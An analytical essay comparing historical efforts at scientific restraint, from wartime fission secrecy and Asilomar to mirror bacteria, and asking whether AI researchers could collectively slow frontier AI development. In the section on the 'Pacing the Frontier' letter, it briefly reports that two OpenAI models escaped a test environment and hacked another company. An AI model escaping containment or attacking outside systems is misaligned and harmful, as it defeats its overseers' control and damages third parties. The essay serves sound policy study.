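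Participation was voluntary, and the Smyth Report concludes that American scientists cooperated completely. By then, though, the German army was overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". War work also soon absorbed most American physicists, so hardly any papers reached the committee, although the arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945.

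### Did the withheld graphite measurement matter?

The best-known claim for this silence concerns graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium, but doesn't absorb too many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was a convenient candidate, and in the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed few enough neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the measurement, but he complied when Pegram asked. German scientists later concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but they never had enough of it. Weart therefore thinks that publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

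Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give good reason to doubt this. Physicists measure absorption in millibarns, and a higher figure means more lost neutrons. Anderson and Fermi got 3.0 for carbon, close to the modern value of 3.15, but Park and colleagues think luck played a large part, because a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured 9.2 for the best graphite that German industry made in quantity. He subtracted what he took to be the effect of impurities and got 7.5, give or take 1, for carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8, so Bothe judged graphite unsuitable.

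Bothe had missed most of the boron in his sample because much of it escaped when he burned the graphite to measure its impurities. Boron absorbs neutrons very strongly. Fermi faced the same puzzle in the same month. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within a few months, and the German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged his finding. The army gave up on graphite because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and obtained the highest wartime priority for turning it into graphite.

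The Germans lacked clean raw material more than they lacked the number that Fermi withheld, partly because their imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940. Werner Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3.0 in 1939, and Hanle had explained why Bothe's figure was higher. Publication might still have had an effect, though a much smaller one than deciding the war. An American measurement that matched Heisenberg's prediction could have encouraged the Germans to look for purer carbon before the army lost interest.

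### What an outsider could infer from the silence

The silence was also a clue that secret work was under way. Flyorov joined the Soviet forces after the German invasion of 1941, and in his spare time he tried to follow foreign research on uranium. Such papers had appeared regularly before the war, but now he found none. He concluded, correctly in the case of the United States, that other countries had made the subject secret because they were building a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

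The effect of his letters is uncertain. Sergei Kaftanov, a senior Soviet science official, later recalled them as one of the essential factors in the decision to start a programme. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had helped start the British bomb project, was less sure. He pointed out in a 1995 review for The New York Review of Books that Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a secret British report that a bomb was feasible. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that this report reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flyorov wrote to Stalin. Officials did nothing with it at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, seems to have suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small uranium project in September 1942. Flyorov's reasoning may have made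 the spies' reports more believable, but that is a guess.

Peierls had unintentionally helped Soviet physicists by publishing a paper on how to calculate critical mass, the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction. He had wondered whether he should publish it. Two Soviet physicists built on the paper to calculate that a bomb needed about 10 kilograms, and withholding later papers could not make the method secret again.

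Flyorov could draw his conclusion because papers in a busy field had suddenly stopped appearing during a war, and he knew the field well enough to notice. But he could infer from their absence only that a project probably existed, not how far it had progressed.

### Races that nobody else was running

Secrecy can also hide that a rival has stopped. In April 1940 American officials and scientists knew that Germany had set aside a large part of a Berlin research institute for uranium work. They did not learn as promptly that Germany had decided in 1942 against a full bomb programme because it would take too long and use scarce materials. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, were therefore racing a rival that had already stopped. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning in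 late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why.

Belfield's other main case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, read secret estimates that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. The government classified the new estimate above top secret, so many people who had believed the old ones could not learn of the mistake. Belfield thinks this mistake brought the missile build-up forward by around five years, and the mistake about Germany brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade. Both figures are speculative, because nobody knows what the United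 States would have done otherwise.

Belfield concludes from these cases that experts should check that a rival is really racing before joining a race, and be wary when officials insist on secrecy. One reader replied that other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information as Rotblat and stayed anyway. If so, secrecy explains why the race began better than it explains why the race continued. Another reader objected that a German bomb would have been so terrible that building one first was a reasonable gamble. Belfield largely accepts this for the early years. Secrecy can also lead people to underestimate a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years after the war to build a bomb, and it took four.

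### Cryptography: when outsiders can rediscover the secret

In the mid-1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, was losing its near-monopoly on the study of codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon described a practical version called RSA. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society of engineers that publishing such work might break export law, but the researchers kept publishing.

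The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. At the agency's request, an association of universities set up a study group, which in 1981 recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse to make them. One member of the group, George Davida, dissented. He was a computer scientist who in 1978 had fought off a government secrecy order on his encryption device.

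To keep cryptography research secret, the NSA would have needed almost every capable cryptographer in the world to agree, but only some of those in the United States cooperated. Many papers went through review without trouble, and public research kept growing. In 1989, after the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

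Keeping a discovery secret may achieve little, even when nothing leaks. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, thought of public-key cryptography around 1970, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found the method now called RSA. GCHQ kept both discoveries secret until 1997, but outsiders made them independently within a few years because the work took mathematical skill and no special equipment.

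Compulsion worked better for a while. American export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, and for years American companies sold weaker encryption abroad than at home. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge held that source code is speech under the American constitution, and an appeals court agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The litigation helped to undermine the controls but left no binding appeal ruling on whether the government may restrict the publication of code.

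### Recombinant DNA: a short pause with a way out

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. The request applied to far more people than the eleven who signed it, but so few laboratories had the necessary skills that most of their leaders knew one another. A large share of the American laboratories also relied on the same funder,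 the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the moratorium, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait. In June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines for the researchers it funded. Private companies were free to ignore the guidelines but generally said they would comply.

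The first known breaches came after these rules had replaced the pause. In 1977, for example, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

The pause achieved its purpose of giving biologists time to agree on precautions. Whether it prevented any harm is less clear. The outbreaks that Berg's group feared did not happen, but further research suggested that most of the experiments had been safer than the group thought, and the NIH soon began to loosen its rules. The moratorium is good evidence that scientists will accept a short delay to a narrow set of experiments when they can see how it will end.

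### Bird flu: a pause that outlasted the attempt at secrecy

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, separately made versions that spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that an accident or an imitator could start a pandemic.

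In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. This was hard to carry out because nobody had a system for giving those details only to the health officials and researchers who needed them. Flu experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, and the board reversed itself after seeing revised papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared within months.

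On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They extended the pause several times and ended it after a year. No signatory is known to have broken it. The few laboratories that did this work had strong reasons to cooperate, because their funders were reconsidering the rules and the public was alarmed.

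In January 2013 the researchers declared that the pause had achieved its purpose and that work could restart in countries with suitable rules. Those who depended on American funding had to wait a little longer for that country's rules. The pause had not settled whether the experiments were worth the risk. The American government stopped funding a broader group of such studies in October 2014, allowed funding again from late 2017, and later cleared new work by both laboratories. The pause succeeded in delaying particular experiments, but it did not withdraw the published methods or produce a lasting agreement to stop.

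### Soviet biological weapons: a secret breach

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Dozens of states signed it, but much depended on the United States and the Soviet Union. President Nixon had announced the end of the American offensive programme in November 1969. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect another state's laboratories.

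The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From 1973 much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used the new genetic methods to make germs more resistant to treatment. Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar meeting, whose organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet government was applying the same science to weapons while academic biologists kept to a voluntary pause.

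In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak from the plant, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not establish the cause. Firm evidence from inside Biopreparat came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. This very large covert project had survived for more than fifteen years despite a treaty banning it.

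Belfield counts the Soviet pursuit of biological weapons as another mistaken race. Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they were cheating too, but Nixon had destroyed the American weapons. The Americans' promise was true, but it didn't reassure the Soviets. Belfield adds that the Soviet programme created a lobby of officials and institutes with a stake in its growth, while the United States removed such a lobby by closing its own programme. Better verification could have corrected the Soviet belief, but it might not have overcome those interests.

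### Mirror bacteria: restraint before anyone can build them

Many molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. Proteins, for instance, are made almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA, which last longer in the body and may be useful as medicines. A mirror bacterium would be a whole living cell made of such molecules.

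In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Human and animal immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. The scientists called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and on funders not to pay for the work, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules.

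Some of the signatories had wanted to build mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards one and gave up that goal. Stopping was easier when the warning appeared than it would be later, because nobody had yet built a mirror bacterium and no company had customers for one. The signatories thought the first was probably at least ten years away.

The call is not enforced and relies on scientists and funders to cooperate. Researchers discussed it at meetings in Paris and Manchester during 2025. By then few people were defending the creation of a mirror bacterium, and the debate had moved to which earlier steps to restrict. A mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins, could make medicines much easier to produce but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a living mirror cell. Some chemists objected that an early ban on such steps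 would block useful work because of a distant danger. So far the call has shown that scientists can agree while the capability is still out of reach, but it has not yet had to restrain anyone who was ready to build a mirror bacterium.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who had to agree | What they withheld or stopped | Who broke ranks | How long it held | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
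| Fission, 1939 | Two leading laboratories, with others in four countries | Neutron measurements | Joliot's team | Weeks | Almost nothing |
| Fission, from 1940 | American physicists and journal editors | Papers on reactors, graphite and plutonium | Two Berkeley physicists, unknowingly, before the committee was working | About five years, mostly in wartime | Kept some results from Germany, but spies reached other secrets |
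| Cryptography, 1980s | Nearly all capable cryptographers | Papers the NSA objected to | Anyone who declined to take part | Never complete | Little delay to public research |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A modest number of laboratories worldwide | Two kinds of experiment | Nobody known | About seven months | Time to write safety rules |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | A few laboratories (39 signatories) | Experiments on spread between mammals | Nobody known | One year | Time to revise funding rules |
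| Biological weapons, from 1972 | States with weapons programmes | All biological weapons | The Soviet Union | The Soviet side broke it from the start | A ban, with a vast hidden breach |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | A few laboratories now, perhaps many later | Building a mirror bacterium | Nobody known | Not yet tested | Some researchers changed course |

The two pauses that clearly held, over recombinant DNA and H5N1, were short, had a foreseeable end, and covered experiments that a specialist could recognise. Neither tried to prevent the work permanently. Secrecy worked best in the United States after 1940, when war had changed what physicists wanted, and worst in cryptography, where outsiders could find the same answers with pencil and paper.

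A success rate calculated from these cases would be unreliable. The number of successes depends on how one classifies the cases. The American silence of 1940 was a success if the aim was to keep papers out of print, but a much more doubtful one if the aim was to stop other countries building a bomb. Counting three of six cases as successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88% for the true rate, even if the cases were independent and drawn at random from all such attempts.

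These cases are not a random sample, either. People remember them because the danger was dramatic or the failure spectacular, and because the participants left letters and memoirs. Scientists who quietly dropped a dangerous idea and told nobody would not appear in the record, and attempts that collapsed early are probably missing as well. The cases also influenced one another, since the flu researchers and the mirror-life group both knew about Asilomar. When a reader made a similar objection to Belfield, whose two main examples point the same way, he replied that he was offering a cautionary tale, not a claim about how often such mistakes happen.

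Famous cases can still disprove sweeping claims. They show that scientists do sometimes stop when asked, and the Soviet programme shows that a signed treaty does not guarantee restraint, even when one of the main parties has complied.

### How AI differs

In early 1939 two laboratories could have kept the neutron result out of print, but the plan failed because one refused. AI has more than two frontier developers, and they work under at least two rival governments. Asilomar's organisers could invite the main people in their field to one conference centre, but an agreement on AI would also have to cover open-weight developers and companies that do not exist yet.

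Money may matter even more. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, published in September 2026, cites Asilomar as a success but argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back as scientific rivals sometimes do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Science and commerce are harder to separate than this suggests. Joliot worried about funding for nuclear power, and biotechnology companies mostly said they would follow the NIH guidelines. But those guidelines let the companies carry on with their business. Neither of the pauses that held required a company to delay its main product while its competitors were selling something similar.

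The remaining difference is in physical traces, where AI falls somewhere between nuclear and biological weapons. A project as large as the Soviet bomb effort is hard to hide. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium, according to Holloway's figures in the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview. A biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory, which is one reason it took so long to prove what Biopreparat was doing. Outsiders can often find the data centre where a developer trains a frontier model, but the same building can serve customers or train a forbidden model, and an algorithmic insight leaves no more trace than Cocks's discovery did.

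## Whether capable researchers would stay out of the field

A campaign to keep researchers out of general-purpose AI would have to persuade thousands or tens of thousands of people, depending on who counts as capable of building it, whereas in 1939 Leo Szilard had to persuade researchers at two laboratories.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, get the lower figure by counting the contributors that AI companies list for their models. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and their draft treaty would have states keep track of the relevant researchers. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5, Google listed 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and Meta listed 559 for Llama 3. The lists for three Chinese models,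 DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, have 199, 177 and 168 names. Anthropic and xAI publish no such lists, so Scher and colleagues rounded the total of 2,708 up generously, to 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. The method is crude, because a list can include people who did one small job and leave out colleagues who were busy with something else, and anyone who changed employers may be counted twice.

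The count depends far more on who is included than on these errors. Scher and colleagues think that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. They cite David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI laboratory and said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. Broader definitions could include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, or the millions or tens of millions who have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate.

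A few hundred researchers refusing to work in the field might be enough for a short delay, but a lasting one would also require refusals from most of the people who could be trained to replace them. If the best 150 researchers left tomorrow, their employers would promote the next 150, who would presumably be slower at first but would learn.

### What researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change of speed affected all projects equally. It received answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues, about 15% of those contacted. About 35% chose a slower rate, slightly more chose a faster one, and 27% preferred the current pace. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers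 shows how fragmented the AI science community*, "much faster", at 15.6%, had three times as much support as "much slower".

In the same survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Yet only about 5% wanted much slower progress, even when asked to assume that no competitor would gain from the slowdown.

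The survey doesn't measure willingness to quit, and someone may favour slower AI progress but still see no point in giving up a job. With a response rate of 15%, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't, and most people who publish at conferences don't work for a frontier developer. The answers are also old. A later University College London survey reached 4,260 researchers, but Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that it took place in summer 2024, before companies released the first models trained to reason at length.

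*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) has a more recent but much smaller sample of 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, interviewed in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies, so those who took that danger most seriously often worked for companies trying to bring it about.

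There is even less evidence internationally. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and on which remedies look promising, and predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. More than 1,200 people eventually signed it, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

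The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow AI development later, should that become necessary, and none of them promised to stop working. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) overstates the request by describing the letter as urging the government to slow development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause".

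The signatories' comments, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, show that they also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI went much further than the letter and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive.

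thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a count of signatures from the evening of 28 July. Anthropic had 546, or 9.8% of the people who listed the company as their employer on LinkedIn. OpenAI had 350 (3.3%), and Google and its DeepMind division had 199 (1.9%). Across the three, the share was about 4%. These percentages understate support among researchers, because the headcounts include non-research staff such as salespeople and lawyers, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. But the letter required little of its signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed its request, so an appeal to resign would presumably attract far fewer names.

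*Pacing the Frontier* explains that its signatories keep working because every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. An individual researcher is in a similar position. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests a conditional pledge, in which researchers promise to stop work on capabilities once a trigger is met. If the trigger is a minimum number of signatures, the pledge suits people in a trust dilemma, who would stop if they were confident that enough others would too. Even before the pledge took effect, the number of signatures would show how many researchers would accept a personal sacrifice, which no letter or survey has shown so far. The trigger is hard to set because the number of signatures needed to stall the work may never be reached, while a lower number may leave plenty of people to carry on.

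### Resignations and refusals

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI. His case bears more directly on whether capable researchers would stay out of the field than many earlier departures do, because his job was to make models more capable. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several people who resigned from leading developers in February had been building safeguards. When such researchers leave, the capabilities work continues with fewer people checking it.

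Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to win would lead to later.

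Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him and stayed. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff publicly endorsed his view, which had not happened after earlier resignations. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Coxon's explanation was that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build the technology first. If he is right, some of the most worried researchers stay in the field out of conscience.

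By November, Coxon had concluded that only political action would slow the companies, he told the news agency AFP (*'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, The Standard, 2026). He spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters the week its stock-market listing valued it at $1.5 trillion.

Google's staff had more success in 2018 with a narrower demand. Google had a contract under Project Maven to help the American defence department analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But Maven continued with other companies, and Google dropped its promise in 2025. The protest changed what one employer did for several years, but it didn't stop the technology.

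In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He was back within days, which shows that a large majority of a frontier developer's staff can act together quickly. But their threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs where they could continue the same research. People who refuse to do such research anywhere have no equivalent offer.

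### Pay and recruitment

These refusals can mean giving up a great deal of money. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people could expect packages that large and that they were not simply signing bonuses. Offers on that scale suggest that employers consider a few people very hard to replace, so a refusal from one of them could matter, but they also suggest that very few will refuse.

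At the end of 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had about 4,000 employees, with stock awards averaging roughly $1.5 million per employee. By July 2026, 10,473 people listed OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn, and 5,567 listed Anthropic. LinkedIn profiles are not payroll records, so the two OpenAI figures don't give a reliable growth rate. They also don't show how many of the new employees do research. Still, they suggest that OpenAI's workforce is not shrinking.

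Shares can also make it easier to leave. An employee who is waiting for shares to vest loses them by resigning, but someone who already owns a fortune in shares can afford to stop working. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but still held valuable ones in OpenAI. He called the OpenAI shares "blood money" but kept them, and after public ridicule he promised to give away their value. The stock-market listings of 2026 and 2027 may therefore give many people enough money to act on their doubts, though these people will also own a stake in the companies' success.

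### Conscience, stigma, employers and the law

The argument that researchers would stay out relies on several kinds of pressure that work differently. Conscience affects researchers individually and, as Hubinger's case suggests, can lead them to stay in the field.

The evolutionary psychologist who predicted a moral backlash in 2023 expected the stigma to drive most researchers out of the field. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, describes a more modest effect, in which companies give way on particular issues because they fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and hire talent. Wiblin's account seems more plausible given the evidence so far. Researchers surrounded by colleagues, investors and friends from the same industry may hardly notice strangers' disapproval, but a company competing for a few hundred people notices when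 some of them hesitate, so this kind of stigma changes how companies behave without shrinking the field.

Employers can also impose rules. Some contracts in Britain bar departing researchers from working for a competitor for up to a year, which delays the spread of know-how, though California does not enforce such clauses. An employer can also tell a whole team to stop, so that no researcher has to decide alone. But a company's rules bind only its own staff and last only as long as management wants.

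Criminal law could apply to everyone in a country at once. Scher and colleagues propose that each state ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, with penalties harsh enough to deter it. They note that most researchers want to obey the law and have paid work. They also think incentives could help, and cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

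Scher informally estimates that criminalising frontier AI research would reduce the total effort going into it to about 1–10% of its earlier level. He reasons that most people and companies obey the law, that banned research would become shameful, and that investors would withdraw. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. There is no comparable ban from which to calculate it. The estimate also assumes that governments want the ban to work. A government running a covert project, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, would exempt its own researchers and probably pay them well.

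### From one defector to a thousand

Suppose the relevant group has 10,000 members and each has a 0.1% chance of defecting, meaning that they continue the work after everyone else has agreed to stop. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody defects is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, so at least one person almost certainly will. But the expected number of defectors is only 10, and the chance of more than 20 is below 1%.

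Scher's range gives much larger numbers. If 1–10% of the effort means 1–10% of the people, between 100 and 1,000 of the 10,000 would go on working. The result depends heavily on the size of the group:

| Who counts | People | Defectors at 0.1% | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A critical core (taking "hundreds" as 300) | 300 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| Technical staff of the top companies | 5,000 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
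| A round figure for the field | 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| People who attend the top conferences | 70,000 | 70 | 700 | 7,000 |

DeepSeek-V3, a strong model when it appeared at the end of 2024, had 199 listed authors. Ten defectors would be a twentieth of that team, a hundred would be half of it, and a thousand would be enough for five such teams, or twice the number of people OpenAI credited for GPT-5. A covert project would need 2% of 10,000 people to assemble a team of 200. Scher's range includes values above and below 2%, so his estimate does not show whether criminalisation would leave too few people for a frontier project or more than enough.

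Two hundred defectors would also have to find one another and form a team without alerting the authorities, and they may live in different countries and have different skills. They would need thousands of specialised chips as well. Because of these obstacles, judging the risk by the number of defectors alone is too pessimistic.

Assuming that researchers decide independently is too optimistic, because people often move in groups, following a manager, an employer or a government. If the 10,000 researchers work in 100 laboratories of 100 people, and each laboratory has a 0.1% chance of defecting as a whole, the expected number of defectors is still 10. But there is now a 90% chance that nobody defects and nearly a 10% chance that at least 100 people do, and those 100 already know how to work together.

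### The unilateralist's curse

A single defector is enough to cause some kinds of harm. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, which arises when each member of a group can take some action alone, such as publishing a discovery, and they disagree about whether it would do good. Even if everyone means well, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic person favours it. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will mistake a harmful action for a good one.

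Suppose that publishing a new training method would do harm, with a true value of −1. Ten researchers each estimate the value, with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each will publish if their estimate is above zero. Each researcher has a 16% chance of mistakenly publishing, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 82%.

If the method needed at least five of the ten to work on it, the chance of going ahead would be only about 1%. When a project needs many people, one person's mistake isn't enough to start it, so the majority has a kind of veto. This protection weakens as the field grows. If 16% of 10,000 researchers were in favour, 1,600 people would be willing, which is plenty for a team of 200.

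An algorithmic insight is much closer to the first case. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took no more computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those chips cost about $250,000 at the prices Scher and colleagues give, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. One person with savings or a small grant could do the work and put the result online, and nobody could then make it secret again.

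Someone who read such a paper would still have to build the model. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes far more computing power, which is easier to detect. One defector who spreads a dangerous idea therefore usually can't turn it into a dangerous system. Even if ideas kept leaking, a limit on large training runs would still work until enough ideas had accumulated to make a small training run dangerous.

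Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that when any member of a group can act alone, each should defer to the group more than their own judgement recommends. If nine capable colleagues have had the same idea and kept quiet, that is some evidence that publishing it is a mistake. The advice works only for someone who shares the group's aims and knows that the other nine exist.

### Do the most cautious leave first?

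The reader whose email Marginal Revolution published in 2023 argued that stigma would drive out the thoughtful and public-spirited researchers first. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are especially cautious, and a campaign persuades half of the cautious ones to resign but only a tenth of the rest. The company loses 180 people, and the cautious share of its researchers falls from 20% to about 12%, so it becomes somewhat slower and noticeably less careful.

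Cautious researchers who leave an AI company may slow it down, but whether that is a good trade depends on what they were doing there. If they were making models more capable and their worries changed nothing, little is lost when they leave. If they would have insisted on delaying a release, the company may become more dangerous even as it slows down. Part of their influence also comes from the possibility that they might leave, and they lose that influence once they do.

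The evidence that this selection happens is suggestive at best. The safety researchers who resigned in February 2026 fit the pattern, but Hubinger does not, and a few well-known cases can't show who leaves in general. No developer publishes figures on the views of those who resign and those who stay. Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's, which suggests that worried researchers gather at particular companies as well as leaving the field. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after leaving partly over safety. Their departure added a frontier developer to the race, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually make a race more dangerous.

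A criminal ban would change who stays in the field more than stigma would. The people still working would be those least troubled by breaking the law and those whose governments had told them to continue. This remaining 1–10% would not be representative of today's field, and it would be unwise to expect them to follow today's safety practices.

### AI that does part of the research

All of these calculations treat people as the scarce input, which is becoming less true. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

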